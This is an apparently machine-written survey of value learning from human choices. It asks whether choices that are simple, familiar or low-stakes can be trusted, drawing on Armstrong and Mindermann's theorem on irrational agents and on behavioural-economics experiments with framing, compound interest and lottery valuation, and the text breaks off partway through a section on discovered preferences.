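# Trusting human choices only in simple, familiar or low-stakes situations

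## The problem the assumption is meant to solve

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to learn what people value by watching what they choose. This is difficult because people make mistakes, and one person's mistake can look exactly like a sound choice by someone with different values. Somebody who goes on smoking may care more about cigarettes than about health, or may want to stop and keep failing. One proposed solution is to assume that people choose well when a decision is simple, familiar or low-stakes, learn their values from those decisions alone, and then apply the learned values to decisions that are hard, new or high-stakes. Most of the formal work on this proposal comes from research on machines that learn human goals, while most of the relevant evidence comes from behavioural economics and psychology.

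### Inferring values from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function (R) gives each outcome a number. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two motives: reinforcement learning might be a good model of how people and animals learn, and engineers could use a recovered reward function to build a machine that behaves well in the same domain.

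Learning what a person wants can be more useful than copying their behaviour. A machine that had learned a taxi driver's goals (short trips, a smooth ride, no speeding) could plan a route in a new city, where copying the driver's old turns would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give three situations in which researchers tend to prefer learning the reward function, which represents such goals: when the machine has to outperform the human, when it has to work somewhere new, and when people need to understand what it is doing.

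Any method of this kind needs a theory of how values turn into behaviour. Ng and Russell's original proposal was to pick the reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin, which treats the demonstrator as a clear winner. Later researchers mostly moved to a softer theory, which they call noisy or Boltzmann rationality. It has people choosing each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. For two options that differ in value by d, the chance of picking the better one is

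1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

where β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person chooses. If βd is 0 the person is tossing a coin. If βd is 3 she picks the better option about 95% of the time. Only the product of β and d matters here, so a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly behaves just like one who cares little and chooses with care. The same holds in longer sequences of decisions: by the analysis in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a demonstrator who is noisier than the observer assumes is equivalent to one with a scaled-down reward function.

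Human error often runs in a consistent direction, which random noise of this sort doesn't capture. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A sensible friend concludes that the student underestimated the work. A model that allows only random error can't favour that explanation over the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no better. An observer who decides that the student overvalues immediate rewards would naturally infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports this worry.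 It finds that an observer who wrongly assumes rationality can end up with a worse estimate of a person's rewards than one who keeps to the initial guess and learns nothing from the behaviour.

### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann set out to show that the obvious repair, inferring a person's mistakes along with her values, cannot work without further assumptions. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The planner takes R as input and produces her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. It therefore contains all of her rationality, biases and limits of thought. They assume that the observer knows the entire policy and exactly how the world works, so further watching could add nothing. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

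Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem.

So behaviour alone puts no restriction on R. A woman who drinks tea every morning might love tea, hate it, or care only about something unrelated to it. Nothing in her behaviour shows that she doesn't have the planner in the proof, even though that planner is absurd because it ignores her values entirely.

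Inverse reinforcement learning was already known to be ambiguous, even when the demonstrator is perfectly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a theorem that expert behaviour in a given environment determines the reward function only up to a certain family of adjustments. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant doesn't change how the person ranks outcomes. Observers can remove much of the rest by watching a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that comes from irrationality is worse. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments need not reduce it, because their observer already has the person's policy for every situation.

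They also put a price on it. Define the regret of a policy under R as the value that the best possible policy would achieve under R, minus the value that this policy achieves. Borrowing a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals, they note that for any policy π a machine might adopt,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its behavior at least half as bad as the worst possible behavior. The observer cannot rule out any reward function, including that one.

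### Three absurd explanations, and why simplicity does not remove them

Scientists faced with too many hypotheses usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference would not rule out the silly planners. They give three explanations that are silly and also short.

Two of the explanations use a made-up reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes in a situation and 0 to every other action. On the perfect-maximiser explanation, the tea drinker's reward function is R_π and she always takes the action with the highest reward. Tea scores 1 and coffee 0, so she takes tea. On the perfect-minimiser explanation, her reward function is the negative of R_π and her planner always selects the action with the lowest reward. Tea now scores −1 and coffee 0, so she takes tea even though it is worse by her own values. On the no-values explanation,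 every outcome scores 0 and her planner selects tea by something like reflex. All three explanations reproduce her behaviour perfectly in every situation.

An example from the same paper makes reversed values seem less outlandish. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing a large pot, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call.

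Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Running p on R yields π, so every compatible pair contains the policy and none can be much simpler than π. But adding a few lines of code to a program for π produces any of the three absurd pairs. R_π, for instance, only has to return 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity. This holds for any "reasonable" programming language, by which they mean one that can express these few operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the right answer has the code "0", but they would already need to know the right answer.

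The reversal trick also works on sensible explanations. If a thoughtful observer would endorse the pair (p, R), we can negate the reward function and change the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is only two minus signs longer. Suppose the observer's preference for simplicity halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, and the two signs add two bits. The observer then favours the right values over their exact opposite by four to one, which is poor odds if the plan is to give the result to a powerful optimiser.

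Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible pair is not even near the minimum, because it must contain a lot of detail about bias. They cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person must include the size of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on contested judgements about what counts as irrational. In one study they cite, American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox, a famous gambling puzzle, was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

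This part of the case is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. An account of a person can contain more information than her behaviour without being longer than the shortest program that generates that behaviour. The laws of physics, for example, imply a great deal about experiments nobody will ever run, yet the shortest description of a long table of planetary positions may well use them. Similarly, the shortest program for human behaviour might use something recognisable as a person's values and biases. If so, a strict preference for simplicity would pick the sensible pair, but only by a few lines of code, because the absurd pairs and the reversed pair are hardly longer, a result that does not depend on the conjecture.

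Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the no-values explanation, and with a small change in how planners receive their input, it does not rule out the other two either. Requiring only a simple reward function allows the person with no values, because zero is the simplest reward function, and requiring only a simple planner allows the perfect maximiser and the perfect minimiser. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it allows hybrids, such as a person who has no values in half of all situations and is a perfect maximiser in the rest.

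### Adding an assumption about values

The data must be supplemented with what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational that observation alone cannot supply. They relate this to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is alone. They do not think the problem is hopeless, though. People constantly judge one another's wants and weaknesses and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

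Some of those assumptions are so natural that only an artificial case exposes them. In *Three anchorings: number, attitude and taste*, Armstrong imagines two batches of chocolates that differ in one detail, with buyers paying more for the first batch. If the detail is an irrelevant number, the price gap is clearly a bias. If the first batch is delicious and the second disgusting, the gap is clearly a preference. If the detail is one of attitude, he thinks the answer is debatable. An observer who recorded only prices would see a similar gap in all three cases.

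Trusting easy choices is one normative assumption among several. Rohin Shah lists others in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. An observer could write down an explicit model of human error and accept the risk that it is wrong, look inside the planner, which in a person is the brain, or assume that what people say and what they do should mostly agree. Armstrong has explored two more. In *Normative assumptions*, he treats feelings and expressions of regret as true information about reward, so a person who complains about a randomly given present reveals something about their reward that receiving it could not. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he assumes that one person's model of another's preferences is informative because people use similar mental machinery to assess themselves and each other.

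Easy choices have an advantage over these rivals because the observer needs neither a list of biases nor a brain scanner, and does not have to take anybody's word. The assumption also quickly rules out two of the three absurd explanations, the perfect minimiser and the person with no values. A commenter on a blog post in which Armstrong presented the same argument gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife in the morning, when he could make a sandwich or stab himself in the stomach. He makes the sandwich. If that choice shows that he valued the sandwich more, we can reject the reward function on which he wanted the stabbing and the one on which he was indifferent. The perfect maximiser is not ruled out, because somebody who chooses perfectly everywhere also chooses perfectly when the decision is easy. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and supplies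 at most one bit of information, while an enormous number of others remain. On his view, anyone who keeps adding clear examples until only the right reward function is left has in effect written it out by hand. The commenter thought that even a handful of examples would remove a large share of the harmful candidates, and the two did not settle how much an easy choice reveals about a person's values beyond that choice.

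Armstrong returns to the problem in *Learning human preferences* (2020), which describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, an algorithm needs only a few labelled examples of preferences and biases to learn to tell them apart, and it can then make sense of all the psychology that people have written down. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm's categories fit the labelled examples but go wrong soon beyond them. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario holds.

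Alice's poker game is a small example of the proposal. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann grant that an observer could probably find out whether a real Alice wanted love or money by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew what Bob was holding. She couldn't misjudge his hand then, so her choice would show what she wanted, and the observer could infer that she wanted the same thing when his cards were hidden. But they add that anyone who interprets a human this way is already making many normative assumptions. These include the assumptions that Alice plays sensibly when she can see the cards and that she wants the same thing when she can't.

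### Where Christiano thought it would work

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar view in 2015, before the theorem. He described what he called the easy goal inference problem, in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought that even this easy version was wide open.

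He made an exception for sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He considered the problem solvable there, and remarked that this had been good enough so far. His example was driving from one point to another. He doubted that the approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, since the consequences of such decisions extend beyond any simple domain. He left open that narrow domains might be a building block for solving the whole problem, perhaps even in a fairly simple way, but he expected that to require new ideas.

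He argues that a machine can match a human expert by predicting the expert accurately, but can't do better that way, because a perfect model of the expert reproduces the expert's mistakes. To improve on the expert, the machine also needs an error model, which marks some of the behaviour as mistaken so that the machine can discard it. This is why he calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Trusting only easy choices amounts to a very crude error model, which treats errors as negligible in one set of situations and makes no assumption about them elsewhere.

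### Reliability and transfer

The trusted domain, D, is the set of situations in which human choices are trusted. Any decision outside D is a hard case. The proposal consists of two claims.

Reliability is the claim that inside D the person's planner nearly maximises R. Her regret, meaning the value she loses by not choosing perfectly, is close to zero in every situation in D. In the noisy-choice model, βd is large in D whenever the options differ by an amount she would care about. The claim puts no limit on how badly she chooses outside D.

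Transfer is the claim that the same R governs both easy and hard decisions, and that only her skill at serving it changes when a decision becomes difficult. Without this assumption, the observer could learn everything about what she wants at breakfast and still have no standard for judging any of her choices about retirement to be mistakes.

Either claim can hold without the other. A person might choose lunch perfectly according to values that have no bearing on whether she should emigrate. Or she might have one stable set of values throughout her life and still pursue them badly at lunch, because she is hungry and the buns are by the till. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, and arguments about easy choices often confuse the two.

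*Debiasing or regularisation?* recounts that before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, economists firmly agreed that people's preferences are complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed in choice. Behavioural research then found systematic patterns in choice that violate consistency and depend on context in ways that seem irrelevant to anybody's welfare. The proposal to trust easy choices gives up part of the old view, since it requires choices to reveal preferences only in simple, familiar or low-stakes situations. But it still needs each person to have a single set of preferences that stays fixed across contexts, which is one of the assumptions the experiments undermined.

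An observer also cannot confirm reliability by checking how well the standard model fits the trusted choices. That model treats people as noisily rational, and it can fit any behaviour that leaves every action some chance of occurring, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes explicit. The reward function that gives this fit need not be the one the person actually has. Evidence of reliability therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments in which the researchers know by other means which option was better for the participant.

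Current mathematical work on transfer mostly assumes that human choices are reliable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives guarantees for a reward function that a machine learns in some environments and uses in others. Its main results assume that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. An extension relaxes this only for people who are slightly mistaken about the objective or whose randomness differs from what the machine expects. Shah and colleagues weaken the assumption differently, requiring only that the demonstrator is close to optimal and plans in the same way in similar environments. They note that if the demonstrator need not be close to optimal, an observer could mistake a person who maximises R for one who minimises −R, however many environments the person was observed in.

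### Tea and pensions

Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee, which is an easy decision, and pension A over pension B, which is a hard one. Leaving out ties, she could prefer either drink and either pension, which makes four possible combinations of preferences. Her choices are the same in all four, but which of them were mistakes depends on her preferences.

| Her values | Choosing tea was | Choosing pension A was |
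|---|---|---|
| tea over coffee, A over B | right | right |
| tea over coffee, B over A | right | a mistake |
| coffee over tea, A over B | a mistake | right |
| coffee over tea, B over A | a mistake | a mistake |

Without any normative assumption, all four rows remain possible, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Trusting the drink choice rules out the two rows on which she really prefers coffee. The other two differ on her pension preference, so the observer has learned nothing about what she wants for retirement. Her pension choice doesn't help, because it falls outside D and she may well have made a mistake.

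Transfer does not settle the matter, because both surviving rows satisfy it. In each, a single reward function covers both drinks and pensions. Knowing that her values stay the same across contexts does not let anyone calculate her values in one context from her values in another. With the drink choice and ten unrelated hard decisions of two options each, there are 2,048 possible combinations of values. Trusting the drink choice halves that number to 1,024 and leaves all ten hard decisions undetermined.

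It would help if, in some respect, the easy options and the hard ones mattered to her for the same reason. Suppose the easy choice had been between two savings accounts, identical except that one charged a yearly fee, and she took the free one. If the pensions also differ only in their fees, and if she dislikes losing money to fees for the same reason in both cases, then she ought to prefer the cheaper pension, and an observer can say so even if she picked the other. Both conditions are needed, and the second is a further assumption about her values that is not part of either reliability or transfer.

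Researchers who carry preferences from one task to another generally assume some link between the tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own goal, but the person also has standing goals that apply to every task, such as staying healthy, staying solvent, and not violating moral and legal principles. Because of these standing goals, the machine can learn something in one task that is useful in the next.

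*Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021) describes a small experiment in which people did a short assembly task. The researchers used it to estimate how much each person cared about features such as changing parts as seldom as possible or leaving tiring steps until late, then used those weights to predict the same person's actions in the actual assembly. For one participant, the predictions were right at 15 of 17 steps. The two misses arose partly because this person had seemed to like leaving mentally demanding steps until the end in the short task, but that preference did not hold in the actual one. The researchers concluded that preferences transfer when the features that matter to a person in the two tasks overlap, and there is no obvious overlap between choosing tea and choosing a pension.

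### Simple, familiar, low-stakes

"Easy" can mean simple, familiar or low-stakes, and each meaning gives a different D. A decision is simple when the options are few, have few relevant features, and take little calculation to compare. It is familiar when the person has made it many times and has seen how it turned out. It is low-stakes when little depends on which option she chooses. The tea drinker's choice is all three, so it is a convenient but unrepresentative example.

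Everyday choices can be simple, familiar or low-stakes without being all three. A patient who must choose between losing a leg and almost certainly dying faces a simple but unfamiliar, high-stakes decision. Ordering from a long menu in a cuisine one has never tried is low-stakes but neither simple nor familiar. Smoking the next cigarette is a simple and extremely familiar choice for a smoker, with almost no consequences on its own, yet many people would name smoking as the clearest case of somebody acting against her own values.

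A careful observer might trust only decisions that are simple, familiar and low-stakes. Reliability is then most likely to hold, but transfer is harder because the trusted choices are mostly about drinks, snacks and which side of the street to walk on. Trusting any decision that meets at least one of these conditions adds weightier evidence, including the patient's decision, but also admits the smoker's. The condition used also affects what transfer requires. If the observer trusts simple decisions, she must extend values from options with a few features to options with many. If she trusts familiar ones, she must extend values from situations the person knows to situations the person has never met. If she trusts low-stakes ones, every momentous decision lies outside D by definition, and she must assume that what people want in small matters also holds in large ones.

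Researchers have tended to mention simplicity, familiarity and low stakes in passing without separating them. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that human bias limits the use of inverse reinforcement learning on tasks that people don't find trivial. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, relied on domains that are "simple and familiar from everyday experience", but they trusted people there to judge other people's preferences, rather than to choose well for themselves. Christiano's example of a domain where the method works, driving from one place to another, is familiar to commuters but not simple, and a serious mistake can be fatal.

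## Do people choose better when the decision is simple?

Dominance lets a researcher tell which option was better for a person without relying on what she chose. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every event and better in at least one, so anybody who prefers more money to less should take it, whatever else they value. Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that whether people take it depends on how the options are presented.

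The participants, most of them undergraduates, chose between two lotteries. Each lottery was a box of coloured marbles, and the colour of one marble drawn at random determined the payment. One group of 88 chose between lotteries A and B, and another group of 124 chose between lotteries C and D.

| Colour | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 90%, nothing | 90%, nothing | 90%, nothing | 90%, nothing |
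| red | 6%, win $45 | 6%, win $45 | 6%, win $45 | 7%, win $45 |
| green | 1%, win $30 | 1%, win $45 | 1%, win $30 | 1%, lose $10 |
| blue | 1%, lose $15 | 1%, lose $10 | no marbles | no marbles |
| yellow | 2%, lose $15 | 2%, lose $15 | 3%, lose $15 | 2%, lose $15 |

Lottery B pays more than A on green, loses less on blue and matches A on the other colours. All 88 people chose B. Lottery C is A with the blue and yellow marbles merged, since both lose $15, and D is B with the red and green marbles merged, since both win $45. The colours no longer match up between the two lotteries, and green now wins $30 in C but loses $10 in D. This time 58% chose C, the worse lottery, although the researchers had announced that one participant in ten would play for real.

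The second pair has fewer parts, with four colours instead of five, but the first is easier because a reader can compare the lotteries colour by colour without working out what either is worth. The majority's mistake was also small. C is worth $2.55 on average and D $2.75, so choosing C gave up an average of 20 cents a play.

Two simple decisions can also add up to a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73%, a pair that amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The opposite pair is $10 better whether people win or lose,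 and everybody picked it when the researchers showed them the combined lotteries. An observer who trusted each choice on its own would conclude that these people prefer caution with gains and gambling with losses, and a machine that acted on both preferences would leave them $10 worse off every time.

### The same payment, plain and compounded

Most decisions contain no dominated option, and the right choice depends on the person's tastes. To measure errors in such decisions, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, offered people the same thing in two forms. One offer was $20, payable in 36 days. The other was a $10 investment that earned 2% a day, compounded daily, for 36 days, which comes to about the same amount. For each offer, participants went down a list of immediate payments and marked the point at which they would rather have the money now,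 which gave the researchers their valuation. Patient people should value both offers more highly than impatient people do, but each person should give both offers the same value. The researchers measured error as the gap between a person's two valuations.

The gap is also the most money that her misunderstanding can cost a buyer. Suppose a woman values the plain offer at $15 and the investment at $10. If someone offers her the investment for $12, she will turn it down and pass up $3, judging by her own valuation of the plain offer. She loses the most at a price just above $10, where she passes up almost $5. At prices above $15 or below $10 she loses nothing, because she would make the same choice in both versions.

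The researchers recruited 504 people in 2014 and another 401 in 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They analyzed 803 of them, after dropping people whose answers switched back and forth within a single list. Each person valued ten matched pairs in random order, without being told that the pairs matched. Among people who had received no lesson on compound interest, the average gap was about 25 cents per dollar of future payment, more than a third of what the plain offer was worth to them.

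Each experiment also tested a lesson. The 2014 lesson was a narrated video based on a popular investment guide. In 2018 the researchers split the video into three parts and followed each with practice problems and automatic feedback on each participant's mistakes. The control groups watched material on other financial topics.

| | 2014, control | 2014, video | 2018, control | 2018, video and practice |
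|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered correctly | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Average value put on an investment that will pay $1 | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| Average gap per dollar of future payment | 24.4 cents | 22.9 cents | 25.7 cents | 18.6 cents |

Both lessons worked equally well by the usual measures. People learned the material and put a higher value on investments that most of them had undervalued. But the gap narrowed noticeably only in the 2018 group, which had practised. The small improvement in 2014 could easily have been due to chance.

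The averages hide differences between individuals. About 60% of the untaught participants undervalued the investment, while the rest valued it correctly or overvalued it. The video without practice raised everyone's valuation, which helped people who would have undervalued the investment and hurt the rest. The video with practice changed valuations only among those who would have undervalued it. Two further versions of the 2014 video suggest that people had picked up its enthusiasm without using the arithmetic. One kept the explanation but dropped the stirring talk, such as a line attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest. It raised test scores and barely changed valuations. The other kept the talk but dropped most of the explanation. It raised valuations about as much as the full video did, but raised test scores much less.

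Ambuehl and colleagues analyse the two experiments separately because they took place four years apart with somewhat different participants. In a supplementary analysis that pools the two, they attribute the difference in results to the lessons, not the participants. Even the successful lesson removed only a little over a quarter of the error.

All of this assumes, as the researchers openly state, that the plain valuation is the right one, and their own data cast some doubt on that. Untaught participants valued a plain dollar payable in 72 days at about 70 cents. At that rate, a person would want about six dollars in a year in place of one today. The researchers suspect that people were either too drawn to immediate money or doubted that the payment would come, although one of the researchers had promised on video that it would. The 2018 lesson also raised the plain valuations, by about eight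 cents for the 72-day payments and seven for the 36-day ones, though a lesson on compounding should not have changed what people would accept in place of a stated sum on a stated day.

They answer with a mathematical result about errors of this kind. Suppose a woman undervalues every future payment by 20% because she is impatient, and by a further 10% because she doubts she will receive it. Both her valuations shrink to 72% of what they should be, and so does the gap between them. Because this factor is constant, it cancels when a researcher compares one lesson with another. The result holds approximately, under certain conditions on her preferences. Lessons that shift the plain valuations need a further correction, and with it the 2018 lesson still appears clearly helpful.

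This means the method still works for ranking lessons, as its inventors intended, but it is less help to an observer who wants to learn values. That observer needs to know how much the woman cares about money she will receive later, because her pension depends on it, and her plain valuation differs from the answer by the unknown factor.

### Lotteries without risk

Attitudes to risk look more like a matter of taste than compound interest, which has a correct answer that anybody with a calculator can find. The best-known account of these attitudes is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It predicts, for instance, that people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100 and also more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. The pattern reverses when gains and losses are likely, so people are cautious about gains and gamble to escape losses. Data Colada,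 a blog on research methods, puts the number of successful replications in the dozens and possibly the hundreds.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asks whether the way people value lotteries has anything to do with risk. He showed people a set of 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 contain $25 and 10 contain nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opens one box at random and the participant receives what is inside. In the other version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Both versions have the same description and require people to combine the same information, but the mirror has no risk. Whatever their attitude to risk, people should value this mirror at $22.50, and anyone who states another figure is making a mistake that can cost them money.

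Each participant valued twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors, with the order of the two types randomized. The main experiment had 184 participants, and further versions brought the total to 673. The familiar pattern was roughly as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, also appeared in both, even in mirrors where nobody could lose anything at the prices that mattered. People who showed the patterns strongly in one setting tended to do so in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk is a systematic error that people make because it is hard to combine many pieces into one value.

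The difference between disliking risk and miscalculating an average matters to anyone acting on a person's behalf. Suppose a man would pay $5 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, which is an average loss of $2.50. If he dislikes risk that much, a helpful machine should buy him insurance at $4. But if he has miscalculated the average loss, it should decline, which leaves him $1.50 better off on average. His behaviour is the same in both cases. A lottery with two outcomes also looks simple enough to count among the choices an observer should trust. Trusting it may mean recording averaging errors as values, but excluding it loses the most direct evidence about how much risk the person is willing to bear, and nearly every hard decision involves risk.

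Critics who re-analysed the data in 2025 blamed a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the questions that checked whether they understood the rules, and participants chose dominated options five to ten times as often as in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Confusion could easily produce Oprea's result. A participant who thinks the computer will open only one box for the mirror, as it does for the lottery, will value the two equally, so her valuation of a sure thing will reflect her real attitude to risk. This would also explain why valuations of mirrors and lotteries are linked across individuals.

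In a March 2025 reply, Oprea argued that the critics had greatly overestimated the confusion. Most of the errors came in the early questions, before participants had learned from the feedback. He also reported that the average participant in the critics' own subsample still made the errors typical of prospect theory when valuing mirrors, and that the critics missed this because they looked at medians, which hide a skew. Both accounts of that subsample can be true, since the typical careful participant may price a mirror correctly while enough others err in the same direction to shift the average. The error would then be common but not the whole explanation of how people treat risk.

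Another critic accepted that people misvalue riskless things in these ways, and noted that researchers have known this for decades. But he argued that finding the same irregularity without risk does not show that it is absent, or different in kind, when there is risk.

### Measuring how hard a choice is

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measure how difficult a choice feels to the person making it. After a participant prices a lottery, they ask how certain she is that the price matches what the lottery is worth to her. They call her doubt cognitive uncertainty. People who report more of it adjust their prices less as the odds change, so they overprice long shots and underprice near certainties, as one would expect if they started with a middling guess and didn't move far enough from it.

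A measure like this could let an observer set the trusted domain separately for each person, since a decision that troubles one person may be trivial to another. But it would detect only the difficulties people notice. Tversky and Kahneman report that the participants who chose the losing pair of gambles were very surprised to learn that two choices they had thought quite reasonable added up to a dominated one, so they would probably have reported little doubt.

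Another approach measures complexity from the options themselves. Economists have built a complexity index for choices between lotteries and tested it on a million decisions in 11,000 problems. The index depends most on how much the lotteries' spreads of outcomes differ. Complexity made choices much noisier, and it explained more of the estimated errors than how close people were to being indifferent between the options.

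This matters for the noisy-choice model. Many observers hold β, the person's reliability, fixed, so they take wavering between two options as a sign that d, the difference in value, is small and the person hardly cares. But if β drops whenever the options are hard to compare, the person may care a great deal. Observers can also mistake noise for a preference. A woman who would choose the riskier of two lotteries if she clearly understood what they offered will pick the safer one about half the time when she has to guess, and an observer will conclude that she is more cautious than she is.

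But no complexity measure based only on the spread of outcomes can explain the marble results. A and C have identical outcomes with identical probabilities, and so do B and D, so the two problems are equally complex by any such measure. Yet nobody chose wrongly in the first problem, and most people did in the second.

In 2009 Wu, Delgado and Maloney gave the same people equivalent choices in two forms. In one, they chose between lotteries with stated odds. In the other, they chose between targets to hit with a quick hand movement, so the odds depended on their own aim. With stated odds they gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, as people usually do. With movements they did the opposite, although they valued the money in much the same way in both. Reaching for a target feels easier than reading a table of percentages, but the movement choices were distorted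 too. An observer who trusted those choices because they came naturally would infer an attitude to risk that contradicts the one these people showed on paper.

### Who decides what is simple

In the marble and interest experiments, the researchers could tell which version was the plain one because they knew from arithmetic that the two were equivalent and that one left less of the calculation to the participant. An observer could identify the plain version in the same way for loan charges, savings rates or pension fees, where a formula connects what a person buys to what she will receive.

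People can choose differently when the same options are described in two equally simple ways. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked for a choice between two programmes. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble that would save everyone or no one. When another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, only 22% chose it. Both versions are accurate and one line long, so a rule of trusting the simpler description can't decide between them. Respondents who discussed both versions couldn't resolve the conflict either. Many still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved and take it when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. The researchers compared the effect to a visual illusion, which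 persists after the viewer has understood it, rather than to a mistake in calculation.

How much error falls depends on what the simplification removes. Easier arithmetic did little, since the same patterns appeared when Oprea ran his experiment with 90 people using simpler numbers. Practice with compound interest removed about a quarter of the error. Error disappeared only in the first marble problem and in the combined gambles, where one option was visibly better whatever happened, so nobody had to make a trade-off. Choices like those are the most reliable evidence in this literature, but they show only that a person prefers more money to less. Her choice of pension also depends on how much money she would give up for safety, and how much income now for income later, which these choices cannot show.

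## Do people choose better when the decision is familiar?

Someone who has often bought the same kind of thing has had many chances to notice that she paid too much or liked it less than she expected. If she learned from them, an observer could trust her latest choices even when the decision is complicated. The economist Charles Plott defended a view of this kind, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996).

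### Practice as a way of finding out what one wants

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, state the hypothesis that people have coherent underlying preferences, but that experiments may not reveal them unless participants have enough opportunity and incentive to discover which actions best satisfy those preferences. Plott described three stages. People new to a task act with some purpose but little foresight. With repetition and real incentives, their choices become steadier and suit the situation better. Eventually they also allow for the fact that other people are choosing sensibly. In terms of planners and reward functions, people have the reward function R from the start, and practice improves the planner p.

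In *Why Experiment in Economics?* (1999), the game theorist Ken Binmore argued that economists should expect their theories to predict laboratory behaviour only if the problem is reasonably simple, the incentives are adequate, and participants have enough time to adjust by trial and error. The first and third conditions correspond to simplicity and familiarity. The second counts against trusting low-stakes choices, because Binmore expects people to choose well when something depends on the choice.

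The words "reasonably", "adequate" and "enough" are vague, so whenever participants violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a defender can say that they needed a few more rounds. Cubitt and colleagues worried that the hypothesis would shield the theory from contrary evidence in this way, so they asked what a fair test would look like. Because what a participant does in one task may affect what she does in the next, they argued for experiments in which each person faces just one task for real, and researchers compare groups of people rather than several choices by the same person.

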